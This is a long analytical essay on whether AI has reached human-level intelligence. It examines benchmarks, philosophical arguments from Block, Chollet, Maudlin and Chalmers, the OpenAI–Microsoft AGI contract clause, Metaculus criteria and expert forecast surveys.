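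The comparison isn't exact, because employees choose which tasks to give an AI system. If they hand over harder work as the systems improve, the success rate can stay flat. But the data is more relevant to whether AI can do a researcher's job, so a long METR horizon alone doesn't show that it can.

Needing help doesn't by itself put AI below the human level. Doctoral students have supervisors, and experienced researchers rely on colleagues to find their mistakes. The comparison depends on whether the system needs more help than a person doing the same work, or a different kind of help. A researcher who asks a colleague to check a finished draft is working more independently than one who needs somebody to spot every wrong turn. Comparing people and machines would require recording, for both, how often a supervisor stepped in and what the supervisor contributed.

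### Why human error rates matter

Whether an 80 per cent success rate is below the human level depends on how often people succeed at the same tasks. METR's time horizons don't show how often people succeed, because they use only the times of those who did. A model that completed an eight-hour task 60 per cent of the time would be close to professionals if a third of them failed it, but far behind if nearly all of them succeeded. Human completion rates on ARC-AGI-3 show how misleading it can be to assume that people hardly ever fail.

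People also become less reliable as tasks get longer. A contributor to the discussion of *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* thinks that by Claude Opus 4.5, models had essentially caught up with people, in that their success rates fell no more steeply with task length. If so, a falling success rate does not by itself show that a system is below human level. But a model's success rate can fall no more steeply than people's and still be much lower, so the comparison also needs human success rates.

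Time to check one's work also affects the success rate. Suppose a job has ten steps, a worker gets each one right 95 per cent of the time, and any uncorrected mistake ruins the job. Without checking, the worker finishes correctly only about 60 per cent of the time. If the worker catches and repairs half of the mistakes, that rises to about 78 per cent. A test that lets the machine run and correct its program, but makes people submit their first attempt, gives the machine that advantage.

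METR compared people and models on at least one task in its November tests, scoring philosophical arguments, and the models did worse. This is better evidence that models fall short of people than the models' useless test designs. To draw that conclusion from the designs, we would also need to know how many the staff would have rejected from people given the same instructions and time.

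## Whether good results are enough, or how they are produced matters

Someone who copies an answer key gets everything right without showing any intelligence. Philosophers have long discussed an extreme version of this case, a machine that stores every answer in advance. If such a machine would pass any test of behaviour, good results alone can't be enough for intelligence.

### A machine with every reply stored

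The best-known version is in the philosopher Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). A person can type only so many sentences in an hour, and English has a limited number of words, so the list of possible hour-long typed conversations is enormous but finite. Block imagines programmers who keep every conversation from the list in which one side always replies sensibly. To make the replies convincing, they might ask themselves what one particular person, such as Block's Aunt Bertha, would say.

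The machine stores the conversations its programmers chose to keep. When an interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. When the interrogator answers, it looks for conversations that begin with the three sentences so far, and so on. The machine would reply sensibly to anything, yet Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because any clever remark it makes, such as a pun, came from one of its programmers.

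Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how a system produces it. His argument rules out only one kind of process, a very simple search through a huge store, and he admits he can't say exactly what richer process intelligence requires. He also uses "intelligent" to mean having thought or reason at all, not being smarter than someone else. His argument could therefore show that a machine has no intelligence, but not that a machine with some intelligence falls short of the human level.

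*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that Block's machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes. If that is right, Block's example refutes one behavioural test but not the idea that behaviour determines whether something is intelligent.

### What an impossible machine can prove

Nobody could build the machine, because it would have to store too many conversations. Block starts from an estimate that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical 20-word sentences, and supposes that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. If an hour's conversation takes 100 such sentences, there are (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe.

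Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible. If someone defines intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly, a single imaginable machine that does so without intelligence refutes the definition. But such a machine is a much weaker objection to Chen and his colleagues, who treat behaviour as evidence of intelligence. Evidence can be strong even if something else could in principle have produced it. Footprints on a beach are good evidence that someone walked there, although a machine could have stamped them.

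The size of the table even helps the yes side. No physical device could store so many conversations, so any real system that talks sensibly for an hour must be doing something other than looking up whole conversations. Its method might still be unintelligent. Block suggests that a smaller store combined with tricks like those of the chatbot ELIZA might do as well as most people, who get bored, misread questions and ramble.

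The philosopher Daniel Dennett tried to exclude Block's machine by counting a system as intelligent only if the computing it needs to reply doesn't grow exponentially with the size of the task. Block answers that this condition concedes his point, because it is about internal processing. The condition also may not work. If an intelligent system has to avoid exponential growth altogether, people might not qualify, since human thinking may only postpone that growth. If postponing it for long enough is sufficient, a version of Block's machine might qualify.

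### Maudlin's objection to the inference

In the discussion at Daily Nous, Maudlin uses the look-up table to argue against Chen and his colleagues. He says the table's impossible size doesn't matter, and that language models now prove that an unintelligent system with mostly good answers can fit inside the visible universe. His argument assumes that the models are unintelligent, which is what he needs to show.

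Maudlin has a better argument about the inference from behaviour that Chen's group relies on. He points out that when people judge one another, they also know that the other person has a human brain and isn't reading the answers off a phone. A quick look at an apple in a shop is normally enough to tell that it grew on a tree, but not if the shopper knows that many people have been working hard to make imitation fruit. Maudlin says that taking such knowledge into account is sound reasoning, not a bias against machines.

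The writer and researcher Eryk Salvaggio (2026) makes a related complaint in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*. He thinks it is circular to use convincing language as the test of whether language models are intelligent, because engineers build them to produce convincing language.

Maudlin's rule is right, but it doesn't weaken all the evidence equally. A result supports the claim that a system is intelligent to the extent that this ratio is greater than 1:

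P(result if the system is intelligent) / P(result if it is not)

Suppose an intelligent system would answer a well-known exam question correctly 90 per cent of the time, and a system that only repeats its training text would do so 80 per cent of the time. The intelligent system is only about 1.1 times as likely to answer correctly, so a correct answer is almost no evidence of intelligence. Now suppose the intelligent system would solve an unsolved problem 10 per cent of the time and the repeating system 0.1 per cent. The intelligent system is 100 times as likely to solve it, so a solution is much stronger evidence. These figures are invented, but they show why knowing how a model learned should make us discount its fluent conversation far more than its solution to a new problem.

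Maudlin mentions other facts about AI systems, such as that they are not organic and never went to school. By the same test, these facts matter only if they make a system more likely to get good results without being intelligent. Training on human text does, but it is hard to see why being made of silicon would.

### Whether new problems answer the objection

Block describes a man who plays chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves in his game against the other. His play seems brilliant, but it is no evidence of his intelligence, because the grandmasters came up with the moves.

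A solution that nobody had found before can't be an echo of this kind. OpenAI's model had no finished disproof to repeat when it disproved the unit distance conjecture. Block accepts that a machine with general mechanisms for learning and solving problems would have its own intelligence, even though people designed it.

No result strictly rules out the possibility that a look-up table produced it. Block points out that a look-up-table machine would be just as unintelligent if a cosmic accident had created it, and a table created by accident could contain a proof of anything. But nobody would seriously offer an accidental table as the explanation for what AI systems did in 2026.

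New solutions answer the objection only for the kind of task they solve. A system could reason through mathematics but rely on memorised patterns when it gives medical advice. The studies in which models answered medical questions correctly even when key information was missing suggest that this happens. A result that a person and a model reach together is also weaker evidence, because some of the intelligence behind it is the person's.

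### Chollet's definition

François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill is a poor measure of intelligence, even when a machine acquires it by learning. He says developers can raise a machine's skill by giving it more built-in knowledge or training data.

He describes a look-up table that learns. It stores each situation with a suitable action, and in a new situation it copies the action from the most similar stored one. Given unlimited practice, it could master any given video game, but it would then fail at a different one. In 2019 he thought AI systems worked much like this. One of his examples is OpenAI Five, which trained on 45,000 years of play at the video game Dota 2 and beat top players. Once the public could play against it, players who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it within days.

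As with exam results, the same level of play is better evidence of intelligence in a person than in an AI system, because people have to learn a game using abilities they also use for many other things.

Chollet therefore defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. In simplified form, a system's score on one task is:

(skill × generalisation difficulty) / (prior knowledge + experience)

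Generalisation difficulty measures how much the test requires beyond what worked in training, allowing for what was built into the system. It is zero if the simplest behaviour that succeeded in training also succeeds in the test. Prior knowledge is how much of the solution the system has at the start, and experience is the relevant new information it receives during training. The overall score is an average across tasks, weighted by how much each task matters. Chollet defines these quantities by the lengths of the shortest possible programs, as Legg and Hutter define complexity, so nobody can calculate them exactly.

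#### Equal skill from unequal experience

Suppose three systems reach the same skill at a new game. Two of them start with 10 units of prior knowledge, and each practice session provides one unit of experience. The fast learner needs 10 sessions, and the slow learner needs 100. The third system also needs only 10 sessions, but its designers gave it 100 units of knowledge about such games.

| System | Prior knowledge | Experience | Total | Score relative to the slow learner |
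|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast learner | 10 | 10 | 20 | 5.5 |
| Slow learner | 10 | 100 | 110 | 1 |
| System with built-in knowledge | 100 | 10 | 110 | 1 or less |

The first two systems have the same skill and face the same difficulty, so their scores differ only because their totals do, by a factor of 5.5 (110 divided by 20). The third system learns as quickly as the first but scores no better than the second, because its designers supplied most of the solution. Its score may be lower still, because a system that already knows so much about the game needs to generalise less. A test of skill alone would rank all three equally.

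#### Conditions for a fair comparison

Chollet's definition implies that a test can compare people and machines fairly only if it controls for their prior knowledge and practice. He proposes that the tasks rely only on knowledge people are born with, and that the designers list all of it. Drawing on developmental psychology, he includes expectations about objects, agents that pursue goals, small numbers and basic geometry. The tasks can't use words, arrows or games such as chess, which some people have practised. The system's developers must not know the tasks in advance. A system with more built-in knowledge than the test assumes shouldn't take it, and one with less is at a disadvantage.

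Chollet's formula counts only knowledge that is relevant to the task, and barely penalises a system for knowing other things. The last condition therefore doesn't exclude every language model for having been trained on a vast amount of text, as a strict reading would. Recipes in the training data, for example, don't help a model solve a maze. By this definition, how strongly Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 supports a claim of intelligence depends on how much it had practised similar games. If it had practised little, the score is strong evidence of efficient learning, and is hard to explain by Chollet's 2019 picture of a system that looks up the nearest case in a table and copies it.

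### Slow learners and evolution

Chen and his colleagues defend slow learners with the example of a chess master who took ten years to reach the level another reached in one. But if both took up an unfamiliar game, most people would expect the one-year master to learn it faster, and Chollet wants to measure this ability.

The example shows that someone can learn slowly and still have human-level intelligence, since the person who took ten years to reach mastery is plainly intelligent. Chollet treats intelligence as a matter of degree and says he isn't offering the one true definition. His measure can rank two learners without implying that the slower one lacks human-level intelligence.

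Elisa Freschi objects at Daily Nous that a gap between one year and ten is nothing like the gap between a child and a language model. An infant learns to speak from very little language, while a model needs billions of pieces of data. She thinks the easiest explanation is a difference in kind, with the child recognising a pattern and the model relying on sheer quantity. Duffy asked whether the gap made the two processes incommensurable, and another reader, Joshua Harris, thought it was at least strong evidence that they were. The gap is good evidence that models learn differently. To test more directly whether they also recognise patterns, researchers can give them tasks unlike those they trained on.

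A defender of the models can also question whether the child has so little experience, since evolution shaped its brain over hundreds of millions of years and that might count as training. Chollet's formula would treat this as prior knowledge instead of experience, but both are in the denominator, so either would lower the child's score. How much the score falls depends on how much relevant information evolution supplied, not on how long it took.

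Chollet thinks evolution supplied people with little innate knowledge, because natural selection passes information to the genes very slowly, and only about things that affect survival and stay the same for a long time. He adds that people share most of their innate knowledge with other primates, so it can't include much that is specific to human skills such as writing or algebra.

This is convincing about innate knowledge but less so about innate ways of learning. Evolution also gave people strategies for turning experience into skill, which Chollet counts as part of the intelligence he wants to measure, not as prior knowledge. If so, a comparison should treat models the same way. Training on text may teach a model facts, which count against it, but it may also teach it how to learn from a few examples, which should count in its favour. Chollet concedes that the line between knowledge and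 learning strategies is partly subjective, so his formula can't settle the dispute about evolution until someone decides where to draw that line.

### Evidence from judgements of news sites

People who think that process matters need evidence of how models reach their answers. *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025) looks for it in judgements about news sites. Its authors include Quattrociocchi, who later replied to Chen's group in *Nature* that AI does not have human-level intelligence. They gave six models the homepage text of 2,286 English-language news sites and asked whether each site was reliable, without defining the word. They then compared the answers with ratings by NewsGuard's experts, who follow a set procedure. The models agreed with NewsGuard on 85 to 97 per cent of the unreliable sites, but two models wrongly rated about a third of the reliable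 sites unreliable.

The models did almost as well when they saw only a site's web address. On a scale where 1 is a perfect score, Gemini's score fell from 0.86 to 0.78 and GPT's from 0.79 to 0.77. This suggests they relied heavily on what they had learned about the sites in training, and less on the pages' content.

In a further experiment, 50 non-experts and a group of AI agents running on Gemini followed the same steps to judge whether websites were reliable. They chose five of six criteria, ranked them, read a site's homepage and up to two articles, and gave a verdict. The comparison covers 27 Italian-language sites. Both people and agents ranked factual accuracy first. The agents also tended to rank openness about ownership in their top three, while people rarely chose it and gave more weight to manipulative language and good writing. The agents rejected 77 per cent of the sites that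 people considered reliable.

Loru and colleagues conclude that models may agree with experts while judging in a fundamentally different way, by statistical association instead of reasoning. Their second experiment doesn't establish this, because it compared the models' criteria with those of untrained people instead of those of the experts the models had agreed with. The untrained people's verdicts bore no clear relation to NewsGuard's. Professional fact-checkers also look at who owns a site, so in this respect the agents resembled the experts they agreed with. Models, like people, may also use criteria other than the ones they name.

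The models' mistakes are better evidence. The models rejected reliable right-leaning sites more often than reliable centrist or left-leaning ones. Loru and colleagues suspect that extreme political language and misinformation often occur together in the training text, so the models treat such language as a sign of misinformation. That shortcut would predictably produce wrong answers about reliable sites that use extreme political language.

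An article in Scientific American claims that models often reach the same answers as people through a process unlike human reasoning. It says that language models cannot do what readers do when they judge a headline, such as recall whether the outlet has a history of careful reporting or ask whether the event could realistically have happened. The experiment with web addresses casts doubt on part of this, because a model that can rate a site from its address alone must be using something it has learned about the site.

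### Bias towards human ways of thinking

In 2023 the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski compared ChatGPT to a space alien that could suddenly talk to people. According to The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, he wondered what kind of intelligence such systems had if it wasn't human. His question allows that a model could think differently from people and still be intelligent.

Block insists that process matters, but he agrees that the process need not be human. He imagines Martians who trade with people, write for human journals and make films that people enjoy. Psychologists then discover that Martian minds work differently from human ones. For example, people might reason directly in English, while Martians first translate each sentence into an artificial language that makes its logical form plain. Block says that denying the Martians' intelligence for this reason would be "crude human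 chauvinism".

Maudlin's standard is stricter. He says that people attribute intelligence to others when they have reason to think those others do something "appropriately similar" to what they do themselves. But he admits that nobody understands how people do it, and until someone does, we can't use his standard to decide which differences between a brain and a language model matter. Block's narrower condition, that a system must not merely retrieve stored answers, is easier to apply.

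Bias can also affect which behaviour people recognise as intelligent. Chollet observes that people readily see intelligence in language and tool use but not in an octopus's camouflage, which is also complex and adaptable. He still wants to test AI on tasks that matter to people, because researchers cannot yet meaningfully assess any other range of tasks. This is reasonable for a question about human-level intelligence, and a machine can be tested on human tasks without having to do them by human methods.

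A difference in method matters when it predicts failure. If a model judges the reliability of news sites by their political vocabulary, it will misjudge a reliable site with unusual vocabulary, and its score on a test without such sites will be too high. So even someone who cares only about results has a reason to study how a model gets them. If two systems would succeed in all the same cases, including unfamiliar ones, any remaining difference in method matters only to someone who thinks intelligence depends partly on method.

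### Consciousness and understanding

Some people answer no because they think AI lacks consciousness or understanding, whatever it can do. Consciousness is having experiences, such as feeling pain or seeing red. Understanding, as many philosophers use the term, is grasping what words mean as well as using them correctly. A system might be very good at solving problems and lack both.

Salvaggio's answer is mostly of this kind. He accepts that language models are useful, and says that a machine that behaves as if it can code is hard to distinguish from one that can. But he describes intelligence as an inner state that makes discernment possible. In his view, a model that passes a bar exam behaves as if it knew the law but doesn't know it. He asks how a model could behave as if it had felt a police baton in its back, and says that it can offer a lonely person language but not presence. These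 claims about knowledge, experience and companionship could all be true of a system that outperformed every lawyer. He makes one claim about performance that better models could prove wrong, which is that current systems don't even behave as if they knew the law in ways that matter in practice, such as valuing truth.

The philosopher John Searle's Chinese room is a similar argument about understanding. A person who knows no Chinese follows written rules for manipulating Chinese characters, and gives good answers to questions without understanding them. Ali Hasan points out at Daily Nous that Chen and his colleagues don't address this objection. Chen and his colleagues say that having a model of the world requires only the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances were different. Someone persuaded by Searle will reply that the person in the room could also give correct predictions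 without understanding them.

Asking what would change a critic's mind can show which question the critic is answering. Hassabis says AI lacks continual learning and consistency, so a model with both would meet those objections. No improvement in performance would satisfy Maudlin. When a reader asked whether results alone could ever be good enough, he answered, "No, of course not." His objection still concerns intelligence, because he thinks intelligence depends on how a system produces its results. Salvaggio's main objection would still apply even if everyone agreed that a system had human-level intelligence in the sense of ability, so it gives no reason to deny that AI has it.

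## Definitions written for contracts, forecasts and surveys

Two companies whose contract changes when AGI arrives have to know whether it has arrived, even if philosophers still dispute whether results are enough to establish that. Forecasters need an answer to score their predictions. So they write down one definition of AGI, or as much of one as they can agree on. Marcus and Brundage did this for their bet, and Hendrycks and colleagues did it with their score out of 100.

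### The clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

OpenAI's 2018 Charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The company's 2019 contract with Microsoft used almost the same words, according to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), published when the contract became an exhibit in Musk's court case against Altman. The contract gave Microsoft commercial rights only to OpenAI technology that fell short of AGI. In 2023, OpenAI's six-member nonprofit board had the power to decide when the company had reached AGI, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI’s six-member board will decide when we’ve attained AGI*.

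The Charter's definition settles some of the six open points. The tasks are paid work, the system has to do them largely by itself, and only results count. But the definition doesn't specify which humans the system must outperform, or how to measure "most", which could mean more than half of all occupations, hours worked or wages paid. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) describes a more exact proposal by Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic. An AI passes his "Economic Turing Test" for a job if it does the work and gets hired without revealing that it is an AI. Mann says "transformative AI", his preferred term, will have arrived when AI can pass the test for half of all jobs, weighted by money.

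Musk claimed in a 2024 filing that GPT-4 and two of its successors were already a form of AGI, which would mean Microsoft's licence should not have covered them. OpenAI's wording left room for this dispute because the Charter includes no measurement that could have proved him wrong.

#### A profit test and a panel

OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly added a profit threshold to their definition of AGI in 2023. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, quotes a summary of a report by The Information, which had seen documents that OpenAI gave to investors. According to the documents, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion. According to The Decoder, this threshold added to the Charter's definition rather than replacing it.

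Profit is easier to count than "most economically valuable work", but it is a poor measure of intelligence. A company could earn $100 billion from a narrow product, such as a system for placing advertisements, while a generally intelligent system could earn much less if competitors sold similar ones cheaply. The count is also uncertain, because someone has to judge what a system is *able* to earn before it has earned it.

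In October 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. This addressed a conflict of interest, since OpenAI stood to gain from declaring AGI and Microsoft stood to lose. The announcement did not name the panel's members or specify the standard they would apply.

The companies also made less of their agreement depend on whether AGI had been reached. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including models that came after AGI. But its exclusive rights and its share of OpenAI's revenue would still end with AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end with AGI or at the end of 2030, whichever came first.

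#### Dates in place of the trigger

On 27 February OpenAI (2026) published a joint statement with Microsoft saying that the contractual definition of AGI, and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had reached it, were unchanged. On 27 April Microsoft (2026) announced that the two companies had agreed new terms. Microsoft's licence would run through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive, and OpenAI would pay Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress".

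The April announcement doesn't mention AGI, but Willison and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* both conclude that the clause is gone. In September, when a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman replied that the term was no longer tied to the agreement with Microsoft and was now more of a spiritual concept, according to Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), a Chinese commentary.

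OpenAI never declared AGI under the clause, so it produced no answer in the almost seven years it lasted. Fletcher and Khan argue that a contractual threshold can reward delay and vagueness even when the technology stays the same. The history of the clause fits their argument, although the companies may simply have wanted terms they could plan around, such as a fixed date of 2032, which leaves no room for dispute.

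OpenAI's leaders disagree about how close the company is to AGI, even though it has its own definition. Huxiu notes that about a week before Brockman spoke, Altman said OpenAI was not quite at AGI, while Mark Chen, its chief research officer, said it was 80 per cent of the way there.

### Metaculus's two checklists

Metaculus, a website where people make forecasts and receive scores for accuracy, replaces broad definitions with lists of tests. Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, asks for a single system that can do four things:

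1. reliably pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, which was on offer for a program that judges could not tell from a person in typed conversation;
2. score at least 90 per cent on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a system can work out what a pronoun refers to when grammar alone doesn't settle it;
3. reach the 75th percentile of students on the full mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, working only from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
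4. learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and the standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

The question describes all four tasks as easy for a typical college-educated person, which is doubtful for the exam, since most students don't reach the required score. The system must also be unified enough to, for example, explain its reasoning on an exam problem or report its progress in the game, so a bundle of four specialised programs would not count.

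#### How many of the four AI has met

Mollick counted three successes in February, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). He credited GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd challenge and GPT-4 with the SAT, which left only the Atari game. These are three different models, but the question requires one system to do everything. A newer model could probably match all three results, but it is less clear whether those results met the question's criteria.

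*On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) calls the Turing test the hardest of the four criteria because it is the only adversarial one. Metaculus's administrators have said they expect reasonably well-informed judges. The students and online recruits who mistook GPT-4.5 for the human mostly made small talk, so their verdicts probably don't meet this criterion.

OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 reports a best score of 77.7 per cent on WinoGrande, the data set that Metaculus offers as an example of the Winograd challenge. On that version, GPT-3 fell well short of Metaculus's standard, though current models would very likely meet it.

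*SAT.* OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored 700 out of 800 in mathematics, and the criterion required about 600. But a model trained on much of the internet has very probably seen more than ten SAT exams, which would disqualify it regardless of its mathematical ability.

*Atari game.* This may be unresolved mainly because few people have reason to test it. Astra could plausibly learn the game, given its near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, but that benchmark doesn't require fast reactions.

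Other obstacles are also incidental. The Loebner contest last took place in 2019, so somebody would have to organise an equivalent test with informed judges. No company has a commercial reason to keep SAT exams out of its training data. These obstacles may help explain why the median date on Anthony's Metaculus question moved later despite nine months of rapid progress, from 17 October 2027 in October 2025 to 23 August 2028 in late July 2026. Part of the change may be automatic, since each month without a success rules out the earliest dates.

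#### The harder question

Metaculus's question about the "first general AI system" requires only that at least some humans can do each task. It again asks for one unified system, which has to:

1. pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges ask difficult questions designed to favour the humans and expose the machine;
2. assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 racing car, or something equivalent, from written instructions and with suitable robotic equipment;
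3. score at least 75 per cent in every subject and 90 per cent on average on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects;
4. solve at least 90 per cent of the interview-level problems in APPS, a set of programming tasks, with its first answer to each.

*When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on the play-money betting site Manifold, defines the Turing test in a way that excludes the sort of casual conversation in which GPT-4.5 did well. The model car task is also an obstacle because it requires the physical skill that LeCun says robots lack, so a system that only works at a keyboard can't qualify.

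Leading models have averaged more than 90 per cent on the MMLU exam, but errors in the exam may put the 75 per cent minimum for every subject out of reach. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema and colleagues, 2024) found errors in 57 per cent of the virology questions it examined. A system with perfect knowledge of virology could therefore score below 75 per cent because its answers would not match the faulty answer key.

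According to *When will the first general AI system*, another copy of the question, it can be settled by a public demonstration, a confident and credible statement by the developers that their system can meet the criteria, or a majority vote by the question's author and two AI experts. A company could therefore settle it without building the car. Brockman's statement that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI would not count, because it was not about these criteria.

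### What the expert surveys asked

AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in autumn 2023 and published the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace and colleagues, 2024). It asked some of them when "high-level machine intelligence" would exist, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It asked others when machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both questions were about what would be feasible, whether or not employers adopted it.

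In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts, as well as superforecasters, who have unusually good records on earlier questions. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a system that does better than a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Respondents forecast when most of the panel would agree that such a system existed.

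| Question | What AI has to do | Date of forecast | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | Pass four tests as one system | July 2026 | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, first general AI system | Pass four harder tests, one of them physical | July 2026 | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | Beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | April–May 2026 | 2047, if before 2100 |
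| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | The same | April–May 2026 | 2050, if before 2100 |
| AI Impacts, high-level machine intelligence | Do every task better and more cheaply than workers | Autumn 2023 | 2047 |
| AI Impacts, full automation of labour | Do every occupation better and more cheaply than workers | Autumn 2023 | 2116 |

The earliest and latest dates are 88 years apart, partly because the definitions differ. The forecasters differ too. AI Impacts surveyed researchers who had published at leading conferences and journals, while anyone can forecast on Metaculus, and those who do may follow AI more closely or expect faster progress. The researchers also answered almost three years earlier, before any of the models of 2026 existed. Such answers can change quickly. A year before, AI Impacts had obtained 2060 for high-level machine intelligence and 2164 for full automation, which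 are 13 and 48 years later than the dates in the newer survey. The Metaculus date for the first general AI system changed less in 2026, from September 2032 in the March copy of Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* to October 2032 in July.

The Forecasting Research Institute's dates also leave out the chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that the panel would agree on its arrival before 2100. For someone who holds that view, the chance that AGI has arrived reaches 50 per cent later than the date in the table. So it is largely a coincidence that the superforecasters and AI Impacts both gave 2047.

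The 69-year gap between AI Impacts' own two dates is the strangest. Occupations are made up of tasks, so full automation should be feasible no later than high-level machine intelligence, the point at which machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. AI Impacts assigned the questions to researchers at random, so differences between the two groups probably don't explain the gap. More likely, people picture different obstacles when they think about whole occupations than when they think about tasks. A median date can therefore reflect how a question is worded as well as what the respondents expect of AI.

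### Meeting the letter and missing the purpose

A checklist works well for scoring forecasts because the same rule applies to everyone, but it is weaker evidence about intelligence. *Montezuma's Revenge* came out in 1984, and a model may have trained on many guides to it. It could then explore all 24 rooms within the time limit by following remembered advice, and so meet a criterion meant to test learning. Conversely, a system that learned any new game in an hour and solved any exam problem would not qualify as weakly general if it had trained on eleven SAT exams.

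Experts who judge the system as a whole can correct for such accidents, for example by ignoring a faulty answer key or asking for a different game. But they would also have to decide how much a missing ability matters, and informed people disagreed about that in 2026. The answer would then depend partly on who sat on the panel, and Microsoft and OpenAI did not specify that in their announcement.

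## How to state a qualified answer precisely

A contract or a forecasting question gives everyone who uses it the same definition. Someone who only wants to answer accurately can put the definition into the answer, using a sentence of this form:

A precise qualified answer names the AI system, the tools and help it had, the reference group it matches, and the tasks on which it matches them. It also gives the success rate, the time or cost limit, the rule for combining results across tasks, the measure used, and the date of measurement.

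The letters from S to K specify a reading of the question, and M and D give the evidence for the answer. The speaker has to say whether the success rate r is the share of tasks that the system completes or the share on which it does at least as well as people. The form covers only results, so someone who agrees with Maudlin that the process matters has to add a condition, such as "without looking up stored answers".

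### A yes and a no about the same model

Both answers can be true of GPT-6 Astra.

| Place | A yes | A no |
|---|---|---|
| S, system | GPT-6 Astra at maximum reasoning effort | GPT-6 Astra |
| H, tools and help | A harness that keeps its reasoning between moves | No notes or stored memory from earlier conversations |
| G, people | The median tester among those who completed the level | Ordinary adults, also without notes |
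| T, tasks | Levels of ARC-AGI-3's 55 semi-private games | Recalling facts learned in a conversation |
| r, success rate | Better than the median on 96 per cent of levels | Any rate better than guessing |
| c, time or cost | Fewer actions than the median, with no limit on thinking time | One week after the conversation |
| K, combining rule | Share of levels, each counted once | None, because there is only one ability |
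| M, evidence | ARC Prize's test | Inference from how language models work |
| D, date | September 2026 | Astra as released in September 2026 |

The yes is well supported because ARC Prize used hidden games and compared Astra only with people who had completed the level.

The answer "no" is based on the design of language models, which retain nothing from one conversation to the next unless software stores it and supplies it again. If Astra is allowed to keep a file of notes, H has changed, so the answer "no" requires new evidence, and the adults should be allowed a notebook too.

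The two answers can both be true, just as a runner can be fast over 100 metres and slow over a marathon. They would conflict only if both speakers filled in every place from S to K the same way, and one said the system matched people while the other said it didn't.

Neither sentence settles whether AI has human-level intelligence, because the tasks are too narrow. Someone could use the same form to say that a pocket calculator matches accountants at long division, which is precise and true but reveals very little about intelligence. The negative sentence does have wider consequences, because if human-level intelligence requires every mental ability that nearly all adults have, one missing ability is enough for a no.

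### Chalmers's test for verbal disputes

People who accept both sentences may still argue about whether AI has human-level intelligence. *Verbal Disputes* (2011), by the philosopher David Chalmers, describes a way to find out whether they disagree only about what a word means.

Chalmers takes an example from William James. A man walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk moves so that the trunk always stays between them. Does the man go round the squirrel? He does if "going round" means passing to the north, east, south and west of it, but not if it means being in front of the squirrel, then beside it, then behind it. Everyone agrees about how the man and the squirrel moved. Chalmers calls a dispute verbal if it arises wholly from a disagreement about what a word means.

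His test has three steps:

1. Ban the disputed word and its synonyms.
2. Look for a sentence without those words that the two sides still disagree about, and that is part of the original dispute.
3. If there is such a sentence, the dispute is not wholly verbal. If there isn't, it probably is.

Suppose Ann says that AI has human-level intelligence and Ben says it doesn't. They agree to stop using the words "intelligence", "human-level", "AGI" and "smart". Ann then says that Astra learns unfamiliar games better than most people, Ben says that without notes Astra can't remember next week what it learned today, and each accepts the other's claim. If they continue and find nothing to disagree about, their dispute was only about what "human-level intelligence" means.

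But suppose Ben adds that no current AI could learn an ordinary office job in a month, even with a file of notes, and Ann thinks one could. A trial could settle that disagreement. To check whether it is part of their original dispute, Chalmers would ask what would happen if they agreed about the job. If evidence that AI could learn it would change Ben's answer to yes, and evidence that it couldn't would change Ann's to no, then they were arguing at least partly about what AI can do.

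If both sides offer definitions, Chalmers suggests replacing the disputed word with numbered terms. In a debate about free will, "freedom₁" might mean the ability to do what one wants, and "freedom₂" the ability to be the ultimate origin of one's choices. The two sides can then ask which one is necessary for moral responsibility. Ann and Ben could use "intelligence₁" for matching ordinary adults on most short tasks at a computer, and "intelligence₂" for doing that and also retaining what one learns. They might agree that Astra has only intelligence₁, and then discuss which one a system needs to be left in charge of an office.

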